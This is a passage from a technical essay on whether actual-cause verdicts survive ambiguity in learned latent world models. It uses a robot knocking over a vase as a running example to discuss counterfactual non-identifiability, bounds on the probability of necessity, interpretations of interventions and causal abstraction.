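Let S be the latent state that the first model computes for this case after we change the action to a′, and let g be its rule for the outcome. A second model with transformed latents computes T(S), where T is any invertible function, and its rule for the outcome is g∘T⁻¹. It therefore predicts

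g(T⁻¹(T(S))) = g(S)

which is the same outcome. The argument never mentions individual coordinates, so it covers rotations, mixing with parents and even the distance-dependent rotation that passive data allow. It does require the two models to agree on what the other action would have done in this particular case, which is more than agreeing on its average effect.

Halpern proved that a single-variable but-for cause counts as an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. So if the vase would have stayed up without the robot's action, that action counts as a cause of the fall regardless of which latent variables or which version of the definition we choose.

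Anchoring the outcome matters as much as anchoring the action. In the sliding vase example, the true displacement is D := U/2 + E_D. If the learned displacement is D′ = D − 0.4·U, then with U = 1 and E_D = 0.2, D is 0.7 and D′ is 0.3. If a designer defines damage as a displacement of at least 0.5, damage occurred according to D but not D′, so AC1 fails under D′ before we consider any alternative. Outcomes are especially prone to this error because they often have no children. In an example from Ng and colleagues, the learned version of a variable with two causes may contain both of them.

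### What pre-emption needs

But-for verdicts are not enough when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. The robot's push was almost entirely responsible for the vase's fall, but the robot is not a but-for cause in any model because the second machine would have pushed the vase over anyway.

Halpern and Hitchcock explain that, to show that one candidate caused the outcome and another did not, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was responsible. In their example of a shooting with two suspects, this variable is the side on which the bullet entered the body. In the vase example it is the machine's force, which is 0.1 if the robot pushes and 1 if it does not. Its mixed version Z₂′ takes the values 0.9 and 1, so it depends very little on which of the two pushed.

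A learner can also merge variables that a verdict depends on. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a single variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's stone hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. When H replaces the separate variables for the two hits, the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency. If exactly one stone hits in every training video, an encoder loses no information by storing only H, and a penalty on the number of latent variables would favor this encoding.

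Showing that something was not a cause requires more of the learner than showing that it was. A positive verdict needs only one witness. If the learner has recovered the variables in that witness component-wise, and every allowed model responds to interventions on them in the same way, the verdict holds even if the other latents stay mixed. For Suzy's throw, it is enough to recover the two throws, the bottle and an unmixed variable for whether Billy's stone hit. To clear Billy, or a robot that was not a cause, we must show that no contingency in any allowed model provides a witness, and a single badly mixed variable could supply one.

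The table lists what survives under each ambiguity, assuming that the models differ only in their latent variables.

| Ambiguity in the latents | But-for verdict, anchored action and outcome | Other actual-cause verdicts, anchored action and outcome | Verdicts about a latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| order and an invertible function of each | survives | survive | survive after translation |
| mixing within separate blocks | survives | survive if we hold only whole blocks fixed | survive for whole blocks |
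| mixing with surrounding parents | survives | a cause survives if it has a witness of unmixed variables; others can flip | at risk if they involve a mixed variable |
| rotation or reflection | survives | depend on the angle and on how close the case is to the threshold | generally cannot be expressed |
| any invertible linear mixture | survives | can flip even far from the threshold | generally cannot be expressed |
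| any invertible function of the whole state | survives | can flip even far from the threshold | generally cannot be expressed |

### Identifiability relative to a task

Kori and Russo argue that a learner should aim for the weakest form of identifiability that preserves the reasoning task at hand. They go through a world model part by part and list the changes that each part can tolerate. The latent state may undergo an invertible linear map and a shift, for example, and objects may swap slots. These tolerances add up to a guarantee about behaviour only if the parts change together. The transitions, the components that each action affects and the utilities must all follow the same transformation T. For utilities the condition is

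Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s)

When these conditions hold and the encoder and decoder invert each other, corresponding policies earn the same expected utility in both models.

The bumped table supports their view that the standard should depend on the task. For planning, Klindt and colleagues showed that a rotation is harmless when costs do not depend on direction. A designer who gives the robot a penalty of c for every broken vase, whatever the cause, can also ignore the rotation, because the outcome is anchored. But if she applies the penalty only when the robot was an actual cause, the rotated model yields a penalty of c in a case where the true model yields none. The utility condition then fails, so the same latent variables are identified well enough for the first penalty but not for the second.

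Their list does not settle which transformations are acceptable for actual causes. Some requirements are too loose. The causal graph has to match only up to Markov equivalence, which can leave the direction of an arrow open, and reversing an arrow can turn a cause into an effect. Kori and Russo recognise that this equivalence need not preserve the effects of actions. Other requirements may be stricter than planning requires. Corresponding actions must affect corresponding components, but after a rotation no single coordinate corresponds to the arm. Read literally, this requirement would exclude the rotated model even if a planner works well with it.

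In the bumped-table example, reordering the latent variables, rescaling them or changing their signs never changes the verdict about actual causes. Any rotation by something other than a multiple of 90 degrees changes the verdict for some bump slightly stronger than 0.8. So the only rotations that preserve the verdict in every case are those that don't mix the variables.

*Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes another standard for comparing models whose variables differ. It counts two models as equivalent if they agree on all the "essential" causal information about the variables they share, including which are ancestors of which. The true and rotated models in the table share the command a and the outcome V. The true graph has no path from a to V and the rotated graph has two, so this standard would probably distinguish the models even though no experiment on the command could. It would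 work less well for the robot and the second machine, where both graphs contain the same arrows.

Comparing whole models is also a stricter test than some questions require. After a bump of strength 1.3, the verdict clears the robot under every rotation, so someone investigating only that accident does not need to know the angle. Training the robot with a causal penalty, however, requires correct verdicts in thousands of cases, many of which will lie close to the threshold.

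## Why interventional knowledge can leave a verdict open

A learner could recover every causal variable, predict the effect of every intervention correctly, and still be unable to tell whether the robot's movement caused a particular vase to fall. Two models whose latent variables differ only by a transformation give the same but-for verdict about a recorded action and a labelled outcome, provided they predict the same outcome for that case under the other action. Experiments do not guarantee this agreement, because they show how often vases fall when the robot keeps still, but the robot moved in the case being judged and nobody can rerun that moment.

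### Two models that no experiment can separate

Let X be 1 if the robot moves its arm and 0 if it keeps still, and let Y be 1 if the vase falls. The robot chooses X at random. In this example U is a hidden fair coin toss, not the strength of a bump. Compare two models:

Model A: Y := U
Model B: Y := X xor U (1 when exactly one of the two is 1)

Model A could describe a draught that topples the vase half the time, whatever the robot does. Model B could describe a vase standing near the left or right edge of an unsteady table. The table tips one way when the robot's arm is out and the other way when it is not, and the vase falls if it is on the side that dips.

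| U | Model A, robot moves | Model A, robot keeps still | Model B, robot moves | Model B, robot keeps still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays up | stays up | falls | stays up |
| 1 | falls | falls | stays up | falls |

In both models, the vase falls half the time whichever action the robot takes, and knocking the vase over by hand or holding it up does not affect the robot's choice. Passive observation and every experiment on X and Y therefore give the same distribution of results in both models.

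Suppose the robot moved and the vase fell. In model A, U was 1 and the vase would have fallen anyway. The model has no other variable to hold fixed, so the movement was not an actual cause. In model B, U was 0 and the vase would have stayed up if the robot had kept still, so the movement was a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the same example with the coin relabelled. In it, a patient took a treatment and died. One model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the other that the patient would have survived without the treatment.

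A designer who has records of only X and Y cannot justify a verdict, whether or not the counterfactual question has an answer. Some people doubt that a question no experiment can answer has one, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about counterfactuals. This doubt seems misplaced for the unsteady table, because the vase stood near one edge or the other and a better-placed camera would have shown which. The doubt is more plausible if U is a physical event that nothing determines.

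### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. The first covers what we can expect given an observation, and the second covers what would happen if we intervened. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Actual causation belongs to the third layer.

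Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, knowing everything at one layer leaves some question at the next layer open. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables and values and no causal cycles. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

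To see why, we can sort scenes into four kinds by what the vase would do under each action: it falls either way, falls only if the robot moves, falls only if the robot keeps still, or never falls. Suppose we move a small share ε of scenes out of the first kind and another ε out of the last, and add ε to each of the other two. The fall rate under each action stays the same, but the robot's movement now matters in more scenes. This change is possible whenever the first and last kinds both occur. If either is missing, the reverse change is usually possible. The general proof uses a similar swap.

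Under the theorem, experiments can still answer some counterfactual questions. If the vase never falls when the robot keeps still, experiments show that the robot's movement was a but-for cause of every fall that followed it. The movement was never a but-for cause if the vase always falls when the robot keeps still. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem is not a general argument against causal inference, which can succeed with added assumptions about the mechanisms.

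An assumption strong enough to answer every counterfactual question from experiments excludes almost all models, so we need specific knowledge of the system to justify it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes justify an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a negligible set of models, but that argument fails for an assumption this strong.

### How far experiments narrow the answer

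Even when experiments don't settle the verdict, they may limit how probable it is. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies the probability of necessity (PN). For the robot, PN is the probability that the vase would have stayed up if the robot had kept still, given that the robot moved and the vase fell. PN concerns only but-for causes, not pre-emption.

Suppose that in a randomised experiment the vase falls in 70% of scenes when the robot moves and in 30% when it keeps still. Many mixtures of the four kinds of scene would produce these rates. The two extremes are:

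| Kind of scene | Mixture with the lowest PN | Mixture with the highest PN |
|---|---|---|
| falls either way | 30% | 0% |
| falls only if the robot moves | 40% | 70% |
| falls only if the robot keeps still | 0% | 30% |
| never falls | 30% | 0% |
| **PN** | **40/70 = 57%** | **70/70 = 100%** |

In general, if p₁ is the fall rate when the robot moves and p₀ the rate when it keeps still,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

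Tian and Pearl showed that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. In the coin example, both rates are 50%, so the bounds are 0% and 100%, and the experiment gives no information about the verdict.

Courts have often assigned legal responsibility when exposure to a hazard more than doubles the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a cautious way to apply the standard "more probable than not", because PN is then certain to exceed 50%. The robot meets this test, since 70% is more than twice 30%. But if PN is 57%, a designer who penalised the robot for every fall after a movement would be wrong 43% of the time.

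The upper bound is higher because the robot's movement might sometimes prevent a fall. The monotonicity assumption rules this out and leaves only the mixture with the lowest PN. PN is then exactly 57%, but we still don't know the verdict for any single fall. Of every 70 falls after a movement, the robot caused 40 and the other 30 would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from the record which are which. A correct model is therefore not enough if the recorded case fits several contexts. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause relative to one context, but an explanation relative to all the contexts an agent considers possible.

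Combining an experiment with ordinary logs can give narrower bounds than either alone. Suppose a trained policy moves the arm in half of all scenes, and the vase falls in 90% of those and in 10% of the rest. The experiment shows that the vase would fall in 30% of all scenes if the robot always kept still. It would therefore have fallen in 50% of the scenes where the policy moved, even if the robot had kept still. Putting 0.9 and 0.5 into the formula gives a PN between 44% and 56% for falls after the policy's own movements. These figures are lower than the experimental ones because the policy tends to move when the vase is already at risk. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends such bounds to graded outcomes, such as intact, cracked and shattered.

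### Random transitions in a world model

Many latent world models output a probability distribution for the next state, given the current state and the action. Such a distribution does not determine how the randomness under one action relates to the randomness under another. We can see this by simulating the 70% and 30% fall rates with a random number r between 0 and 1.

| Simulation of the alternative | Vase falls if the robot moves | Vase falls if the robot keeps still | PN |
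|---|---|---|---|
| same number, same rule | r < 0.7 | r < 0.3 | 57% |
| same number, reversed rule | r < 0.7 | r ≥ 0.7 | 100% |
| fresh number r′ | r < 0.7 | r′ < 0.3 | 70% |

All three simulations match the training data equally well. A researcher who reruns a world model with the same random seed will get a definite answer about the alternative action, but the answer may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes. Kori and Russo require the transitions of equivalent world models to match only in distribution, so the three are equivalent by that standard.

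Whether drawing a fresh number is appropriate depends on what the randomness represents. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that, under its treatment of language models, counterfactual distributions have the same form as observational ones when we condition only on the root variable. That may suit a text generator, whose randomness comes from its own sampling. For a robot, the randomness often stands for physical facts the model has left out, such as which edge the vase was near. Those facts would have been the same if the arm had stayed still, so a fresh draw ignores what we learned about them from the fall.

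A model that outputs a single prediction, as LeWorldModel does, has the same problem. Suppose a vase slides 0.4 on average when the arm moves and 0.3 when it doesn't, and in one case it slides 0.7 after a movement. If we compare the actual 0.7 with the 0.3 predicted without movement, the arm appears to be responsible for 0.4, although moving it adds only 0.1 on average. The other 0.3 is chance variation, and the model's predictions don't determine whether that variation would have been the same without the movement.

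### What deterministic and monotone mechanisms restore

If the state and the action fully determine the next state, we can answer the counterfactual question by running the model again from the same state with the other action. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* confirms that interventions settle all counterfactuals in a fully deterministic model. But the state has to include everything that affects the next state. Both models in the coin example have deterministic equations, and the verdict is open only because U is missing from the record.

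For a continuous outcome, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that more noise always means more displacement, whichever action the robot takes. In the sliding example, let the noise be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 under both actions, and suppose the vase falls if it slides 0.5 or more. The actual displacement of 0.7 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, or at about the 93rd percentile. Under this assumption, the displacement would have been at the same percentile had the robot kept still. The vase would have slid 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and fallen anyway, so the movement was not a cause of the fall.

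Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove that this percentile rule is the only possible answer when the noise is one-dimensional and independent of the action, and the outcome always increases or always decreases with the noise. They credit an earlier proof to Lu and others (2020).

The noise must push the vase in the same direction under every action. If it pushes the vase forwards when the arm moves and backwards when it doesn't, the displacement without the movement would have been 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The vase would have stayed up, so the verdict reverses, even though both models predict the same distribution for each action. The unsteady table has this kind of reversal, since standing near the left edge is dangerous under one action and safe under the other.

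The percentile rule also requires an outcome that reveals the noise. A label that records only "fell" does not reveal it, which is why monotonicity left individual verdicts open above. A designer should therefore apply the rule to the displacement, then check whether the result crosses the threshold.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies a broader class of models in which, for any fixed causes, each noise value produces a different outcome. We can therefore recover the noise from the causes and the outcome. Additive noise is a special case. Two such models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when one invertible function, which does not depend on the causes, maps the noise in one model to the noise in the other.

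With noise in several dimensions, that condition can easily fail. Suppose the vase slides in a plane, the table's edge is 0.5 away in the first direction, and the noise in the actual case was (0.3, 0). One model applies the same noise when the robot keeps still, which takes the vase to (0.6, 0) and over the edge. Another model rotates the noise by 90 degrees only when the robot keeps still, which takes the vase to (0.3, 0.3), where it stays on the table. Gaussian noise with equal spread in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman conclude that no amount of observational data can distinguish such models. Randomising the action does not distinguish them either. Unlike the rotations of latent variables discussed earlier, which applied to the whole model, this rotation depends on the action and leaves the variables unchanged.

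Logging extra variables can help identify counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are identifiable for multi-dimensional noise if a logged variable Z accounts for all the dependence between the noise and the action, and shifts the noise distribution in enough different ways. Their theorem also requires the mechanism to vary smoothly with its causes, so it suits a push of variable force better than a choice between moving and keeping still. For one-dimensional noise that influences the action, a randomly assigned policy version can be used instead of Z if it affects the outcome only through the action and changes the action enough.

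The researchers tested these ideas on simulated video streaming, where the hidden noise is network capacity and the action is video quality. Higher capacity always increases download speed, so monotonicity is plausible. Their method's squared error in counterfactual speeds was 4% to 10% of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that video quality does not affect speed. They could measure this error only because the streaming was simulated, which let them replay the same hidden capacity at a different video quality.

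When no theorem applies, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest training a second model to fit the data as well as the first while making its counterfactuals as different as possible. In an example with monotone noise, the fit got worse as soon as the counterfactuals began to differ. With two-dimensional noise, the fit stayed good until the difference was about as large as the intervention's typical effect. Finding such a model shows that the verdict may be open, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it is settled, because the search could have missed it.

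### Could a capable agent have learned the answer?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a version of the claim that a robot must have learned the right causal model if it copes well with many situations. For almost all environments in the class they considered, if an agent makes optimal decisions under a wide range of interventions, those decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect its reward. Nearly optimal decisions determine them approximately.

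Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved a related result in *General Agents Need World Models*. If an agent can achieve many multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to estimate the environment's transition probabilities, and the estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals.

These results are strong evidence against the view that an agent could be this capable without any model of its world. But a causal graph with probabilities, like a set of transition probabilities, determines the answers only to questions about observations and interventions. Kori and Russo also observe that researchers in this area often treat a world model mainly as a transition model.

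Ordinary rewards cannot take us further. The expected reward of a policy π is

Σ P_π(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over possible histories τ, R(τ) is the total reward for a history and P_π(τ) is its probability under the policy. That probability depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities. Models A and B have the same transition probabilities, so every policy earns the same expected reward in both, and an optimal agent has no reason to behave differently.

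If the agent saw U before acting, its behaviour could distinguish the models. In model B it could save the vase every time by moving only when U = 1, while in model A it would lose the vase half the time whatever it did. But U would then be part of the observed state, and an experiment that recorded U would also distinguish the models.

The theorems also assume that much of the earlier problem is already solved. Richens and Everitt start from a fixed set of variables and interventions on them, and Richens, Everitt and Abel assume that the agent observes the full state. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the other variables that determine its reward, so it does not cover a robot rewarded for the state of a vase it can knock over. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such cases in 2025.

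The argument about expected reward would not apply to a reward that included the causal penalty, because such a reward would depend on what would have happened otherwise. But someone would have to decide after each fall whether the penalty applied, and they would already need the verdict to do so.

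## Which actions count as interventions, and how coarse the variables are

So far we have assumed that we know which intervention each action carries out. For example, we treated picking up the vase and putting it down at random as an intervention only on the vase's displacement. This assumption is much less obvious for one coordinate of a latent vector than for a vase.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, separate four things that discussions of causal models often run together:

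- the actions people can take in the world, including doing nothing, each of which produces its own distribution of raw data, such as images
- a representation, which is a function that turns the raw data into a few variables
- a causal model over those variables, which has to fit the data that people collect without acting
- an interpretation, which is a rule that lists the interventions in the model that each action counts as

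A model is valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the results of every action that counts as an intervention. Other actions can't refute the model, because it makes no predictions about them. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal graphs with probabilities rather than structural equations, but they think the same points apply to both.

### The circular interpretation

The mathematical definition of an intervention suggests that an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable's mechanism in the specified way and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. A mechanism here is the distribution of a variable given its causes in the model, so we can't apply this rule without first assuming the model.

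Suppose someone believes that the vase's displacement D causes the bump U, when in fact D := U/2 + E_D. If the variables are Gaussian, the reversed model fits passive data perfectly. To test it, we put the vase down at random and find that the bumps no longer vary with the displacement, although the reversed model predicts that they should. A defender of the model can reply that the experiment must also have interfered with the bumps, because they stopped depending on the displacement. Under the natural interpretation, this reply is correct. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a defender can always make it, because an action counts as an intervention exactly when the model predicts its results correctly. Every model that fits the passive data is then valid, and no experiment can refute it.

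We could look for a better interpretation, and they list four properties that it might have:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
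- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph does not count as any intervention.

Together, these properties lead back to the circular interpretation, though each sounds reasonable on its own. To see why, take any action that changes the distribution of the variables and counts as some intervention d.

1. By D4, the action's results are compatible with the graph. There is therefore an intervention b that predicts exactly these results, although b may have to change every mechanism at once.
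2. Suppose we now consider b as well. By D1 the action counts as b, and by D3 it still counts as d.
3. By D2, b and d have the same predicted results, so the prediction for d was correct.

The argument works because b can be flexible enough to describe any result the graph allows. Flexible alignment maps cause a similar problem in tests of neural networks, where they let almost any algorithm pass.

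### Two ways out and their costs

One way to avoid the circularity is to count only perfect interventions, which gives up D1. Data can then refute the reversed model. Suppose U and E_D both have variance 1, and people bump the table harder, raising the average of U by 1 and the average of D by 0.5. In the reversed model, this counts as a perfect intervention on D, and the model predicts that the average of U will rise by only 0.2.

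The other way is to treat every action as a single-variable intervention, which gives up D2. An action then counts as an intervention on D whenever it changes D's mechanism in the specified way, even if it also changes other mechanisms. Putting the vase down at random now refutes the reversed model, because its defender can no longer claim that the experiment also interfered with the bumps.

Both rules can also lead us to reject the correct model. Suppose people bump the table with an average strength of 2 instead of 1, and someone has also waxed it, so that D := U + E_D. Under either rule, this counts as an intervention on the bump alone, so the correct model predicts an average displacement of 1, but the vase slides 2 on average. In general, the perfect-only rule can fail when an action cuts one variable off from its causes and softly changes another, and the single-variable rule can fail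 when an action changes any two variables. Such cases are harder to rule out when people can take more actions.

The single-variable rule can favour a model with the causal arrow reversed. Jørgensen and colleagues construct four actions on two binary variables. Each action changes both variables in the model that generated the data, but is chosen so that it looks like a change to only one variable in the reversed model. The reversed model is therefore valid under the rule, while the original is not.

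They also consider counting only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. If volunteers in a study of smoking also start to exercise, we can't tell from their results what smoking alone does to the heart, so we could exclude them for doing more than the intervention required. But whether a model is correct can then depend on how we define simplicity. In one of their examples, a person can go to any of three spots on the left, which pay +1, −1 and +1. A model predicts that going left pays +1 two times out of three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a spot at random, but wrong if it is the shortest walk, which always ends at the middle spot and pays −1.

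### Identified variables and wrong predictions

The same difficulty limits what identifiability theorems can guarantee. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two latent variables, A and B, where A causes B with strength ½. The training data contain ordinary scenes and one perfect intervention on each variable, so if the mixing function is linear, the theorem of Squires and colleagues guarantees that both variables can be recovered up to order and scale. A new action then raises the average of A by 1 and also changes B's mechanism. Under both the perfect-only and the single-variable rule, this action counts as an intervention on A. The model therefore predicts that B will rise by 0.5, but B rises by 1.

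It seems right to say that the model is fine and the new action was not an intervention on A alone, but we need a way to know this before seeing the results. Correct predictions therefore depend on assumptions about every action anyone might take, while the assumptions of an identifiability theorem cover only the actions in the training data.

Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that no causal representation is unique. They define a representation as causal, relative to an interpretation and a list of interventions, if some model over its variables is valid. If every possible action changes only one variable, all the reordered and rescaled versions that von Kügelgen and colleagues treat as equivalent meet this definition. Representations that are not equivalent can meet it too. Even a representation that maps every image to zero does, so the definition needs further requirements to rule out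 useless representations.

A coarser representation can also be valid where a finer one fails. Suppose X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and noise, and people can fix X₁, X₂ or both. Under the single-variable rule, fixing both counts as fixing X₁ alone, so the finer model wrongly predicts that X₂ will still vary. If we replace X₁ and X₂ with their sum, the model correctly predicts the effect of every action.

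### Total cholesterol

Adding two variables together can also make a model fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The current consensus is that one component, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart.

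Jørgensen and colleagues give a simplified numerical version. LDL and HDL are independent standard Gaussians, and a heart-disease score averages 2·LDL − HDL. Suppose a researcher records only the score and the total, TC = LDL + HDL. Their covariance is 2 − 1 = 1 and the variance of the total is 2, so the score rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts an average score of 0.5 if someone raises the average total from 0 to 1.

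| How the average total rises by 1 | Predicted average score | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|
| LDL rises by 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| each rises by ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the perfect-only rule, a diet that acts only through LDL refutes the model, and researchers can discover this without knowing that cholesterol has components. Under the circular interpretation, the same diet doesn't refute the model, because a defender would say that only the diet in the last row intervenes on total cholesterol alone, and that the others must also have changed how the heart responds to total cholesterol.

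Reversing the arrow also gives a wrong prediction. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, raising the average score by 1 should raise the average total by 1/6, but a diet that raises LDL by ½ raises the score by 1 and the total by ½. Under the single-variable rule, no causal model of these two variables correctly predicts the effects of changing each of them.

Spirtes and Scheines used the cholesterol case in 2004 to illustrate ambiguous manipulation, which occurs when a variable can be set to the same value in several ways that have different effects. "Raise total cholesterol by 1" is ambiguous in this way, and so is an instruction to change a latent coordinate that blends the bump with the arm.

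### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues start with a function τ that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones, and a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model. A second function, ω, assigns each of these an intervention in the coarse model. The transformation is exact if, for every allowed intervention i,

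τ(P_detailed under i) = P_coarse under ω(i)

Intervening on the detailed variables and then computing the coarse ones must give the same distribution as intervening directly on the coarse model. Every intervention considered in the coarse model must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention. If one detailed intervention adds further changes to another, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way.

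Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging many small causes can be exact in a linear model if each cause has the same total effect and people intervene on all of them together. LDL and HDL don't meet the first condition because their effects are 2 and −1. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general come from inexact transformations.

Beckers and Halpern proposed a stricter notion of abstraction in 2019, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that an abstraction that meets it can still turn a valid model into an invalid one. Their example replaces a random number from 1 to 4 with two binary digits. Setting the number to 1 sets both digits to 0. Under the single-variable rule, this action also counts as setting only the second digit, so the two-digit model wrongly predicts that the first will still vary. The problem seems to lie more with the single-variable rule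 than with the abstraction, since the action set both digits.

Their more serious objection is that an abstraction specifies which coarse intervention corresponds to which detailed one, but not which actions carry out the detailed interventions. Adding a still more detailed model would raise the same question about that model's interventions.

They recognise an exception for artificial neural networks, where a researcher can set an activation directly, so there is no doubt what the intervention was. The exception also applies to the latent coordinates of a world model. But setting a coordinate only shows what the network would predict, not which action in the room would have the same effect.

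### Merging variables and moving thresholds

Even an exact transformation can change which events count as actual causes. In the earlier pre-emption example, the robot pushes the vase with force 1 and the second machine adds 0.1, but the machine would have supplied 1 if the robot had not pushed. The robot's push is an actual cause because we can hold the machine's force at 0.1, and without the push that is less than the 0.5 needed to topple the vase.

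We can now merge the two forces into their total and record whether the robot pushed. The total is 1.1 if the robot pushes and 1.0 if it doesn't, and the vase responds only to the total. If we cancel the robot's push, the vase falls whether we let the total drop to 1.0 or hold it at 1.1, so the push is no longer a cause. Yet this transformation meets Rubenstein and colleagues' definition if the allowed interventions are fixing the robot's force and fixing both forces together. They leave counterfactual reasoning for future work, and this example shows why agreement about interventions is not enough for it.

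Moving a threshold can have the same effect. Suppose a model records the machine's contribution as a binary variable M, which is 1 if the machine's force reaches some threshold. In the logs, the machine is sometimes switched off and its force is 0. The rule "the vase falls if the robot pushes or M = 1" fits every case in the logs whether the threshold is 0.05 or 0.5.

| Threshold for M | M when the robot pushes | M if it had not pushed | Is the robot's push a cause by itself? |
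|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | yes |

With the lower threshold, M means roughly "the machine touches the vase". M is 1 in the actual case, so the vase falls without the robot's push whether or not we hold M fixed, and the robot and the machine are a cause only together. With the higher threshold, M means "the machine pushes hard enough to topple the vase alone". M is 0 in the actual case, and the vase stays up if we hold M at 0 and cancel the robot's push. These two models correspond to the coarse and detailed versions of Suzy and Billy, but they differ only in where someone set the threshold.

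### Choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock offer several grounds for criticising a choice of variables.

A variable needs enough values to express the effects in question. In one example, a stuck door opens only after a hard push, but any push sets off the burglar alarm. A variable that records only whether someone pushed hard can predict whether the door opens but not whether the alarm goes off, so the model needs separate values for no push, a normal push and a hard push.

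Different variables should not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not be separate variables, because no one could set the first to false and the second to true. By this standard, a model should not include total cholesterol alongside all of its components. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) relaxes this rule by allowing variables related by an equation, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104 then requires disconnecting the Celsius value from its usual cause so that it can change to 40. For cholesterol, the modeller would likewise have to specify which components may change when the total does, which removes the ambiguity about how the total is changed.

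Events at different times usually need different variables. If a camper cancels a June trip because of a forest fire in May, but would have started one on that trip, a single "forest fire" variable makes the equations circular. Latent world models avoid this problem because they have a separate state for each frame.

A verdict about causation should be stable as the modeller adds detail. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object to stopping at any particular model. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables change verdicts only when they change the pattern of causal paths. For example, adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire doesn't change the verdict, but adding variables for whose stone hit the bottle can, because it creates a new path.

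By these criteria, the 0.05 threshold in the example above is a poor choice because it makes "set M to 1" ambiguous. With the robot idle, forces of 0.1 and 1 both count as M = 1, but only the second knocks the vase over. Splitting the total force into its two parts creates a second path from the robot to the vase, a sign that the verdict may change.

The criteria are less helpful for rotated latent variables. In the rotated model of the bumped table, each coordinate can take any value regardless of the other, so the two are not logically related. The rotated model does have extra paths from the robot's command to the fall, but from these we can infer only that the verdict might change, not which verdict is right.

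### Does experimental practice settle the question?

A scientist might reply that this problem rarely arises in practice. A drug trial's protocol specifies the pill, the dose and the placebo before anyone sees the results. If a doctor also puts the treated patients on an exercise programme, the doctor has broken the protocol, whatever happens to the patients. Jørgensen and colleagues largely accept this. They think successful science often relies on such unstated restrictions, which come from protocols, background knowledge and convention.

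Defining interventions by protocol answers the circularity problem well, because the definition doesn't depend on the model's predictions. It doesn't guarantee that the variables are well chosen, since the cholesterol researchers had protocols too. But when their results conflicted, other researchers could find the source of the disagreement by checking what the diets had contained.

The reply also works for the parts of a robot's world that people can name. Engineers can describe, without referring to any latent variable, how to clamp the arm, send a different command or put the vase down at random. They can also check whether someone has waxed the table as well. This is enough to specify the alternative action in a but-for question about a recorded command and a labelled fall.

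It is much weaker for variables that no human named. Suppose an engineer wants to set the 17th latent coordinate to 0 without changing the others. She could search for actions that have this effect on the encodings, but several might qualify, just as several diets raise total cholesterol by the same amount. If she accepts only actions whose results match the model's predictions, the test is circular again. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that human intuition can settle such cases in causal representation learning. They add that shared conventions are even less likely when a language model proposes the experiments and a human carries them out.

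For actual causes, this affects the contingency as well as the candidate cause. In the bottle example, we know what it would mean for Billy's stone to miss even though he threw it, because someone could catch it in the air. In the rotated model of the bumped table, the robot counts as a cause only because we hold Z₂, the difference between the arm's movement and the bump, at 0 while the command changes. Nobody has a protocol for holding Z₂ at 0. An engineer could write one once she knew that Z₂ was this difference, but she would first have to identify the arm and the bump.

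## How actual causes are computed in learned models

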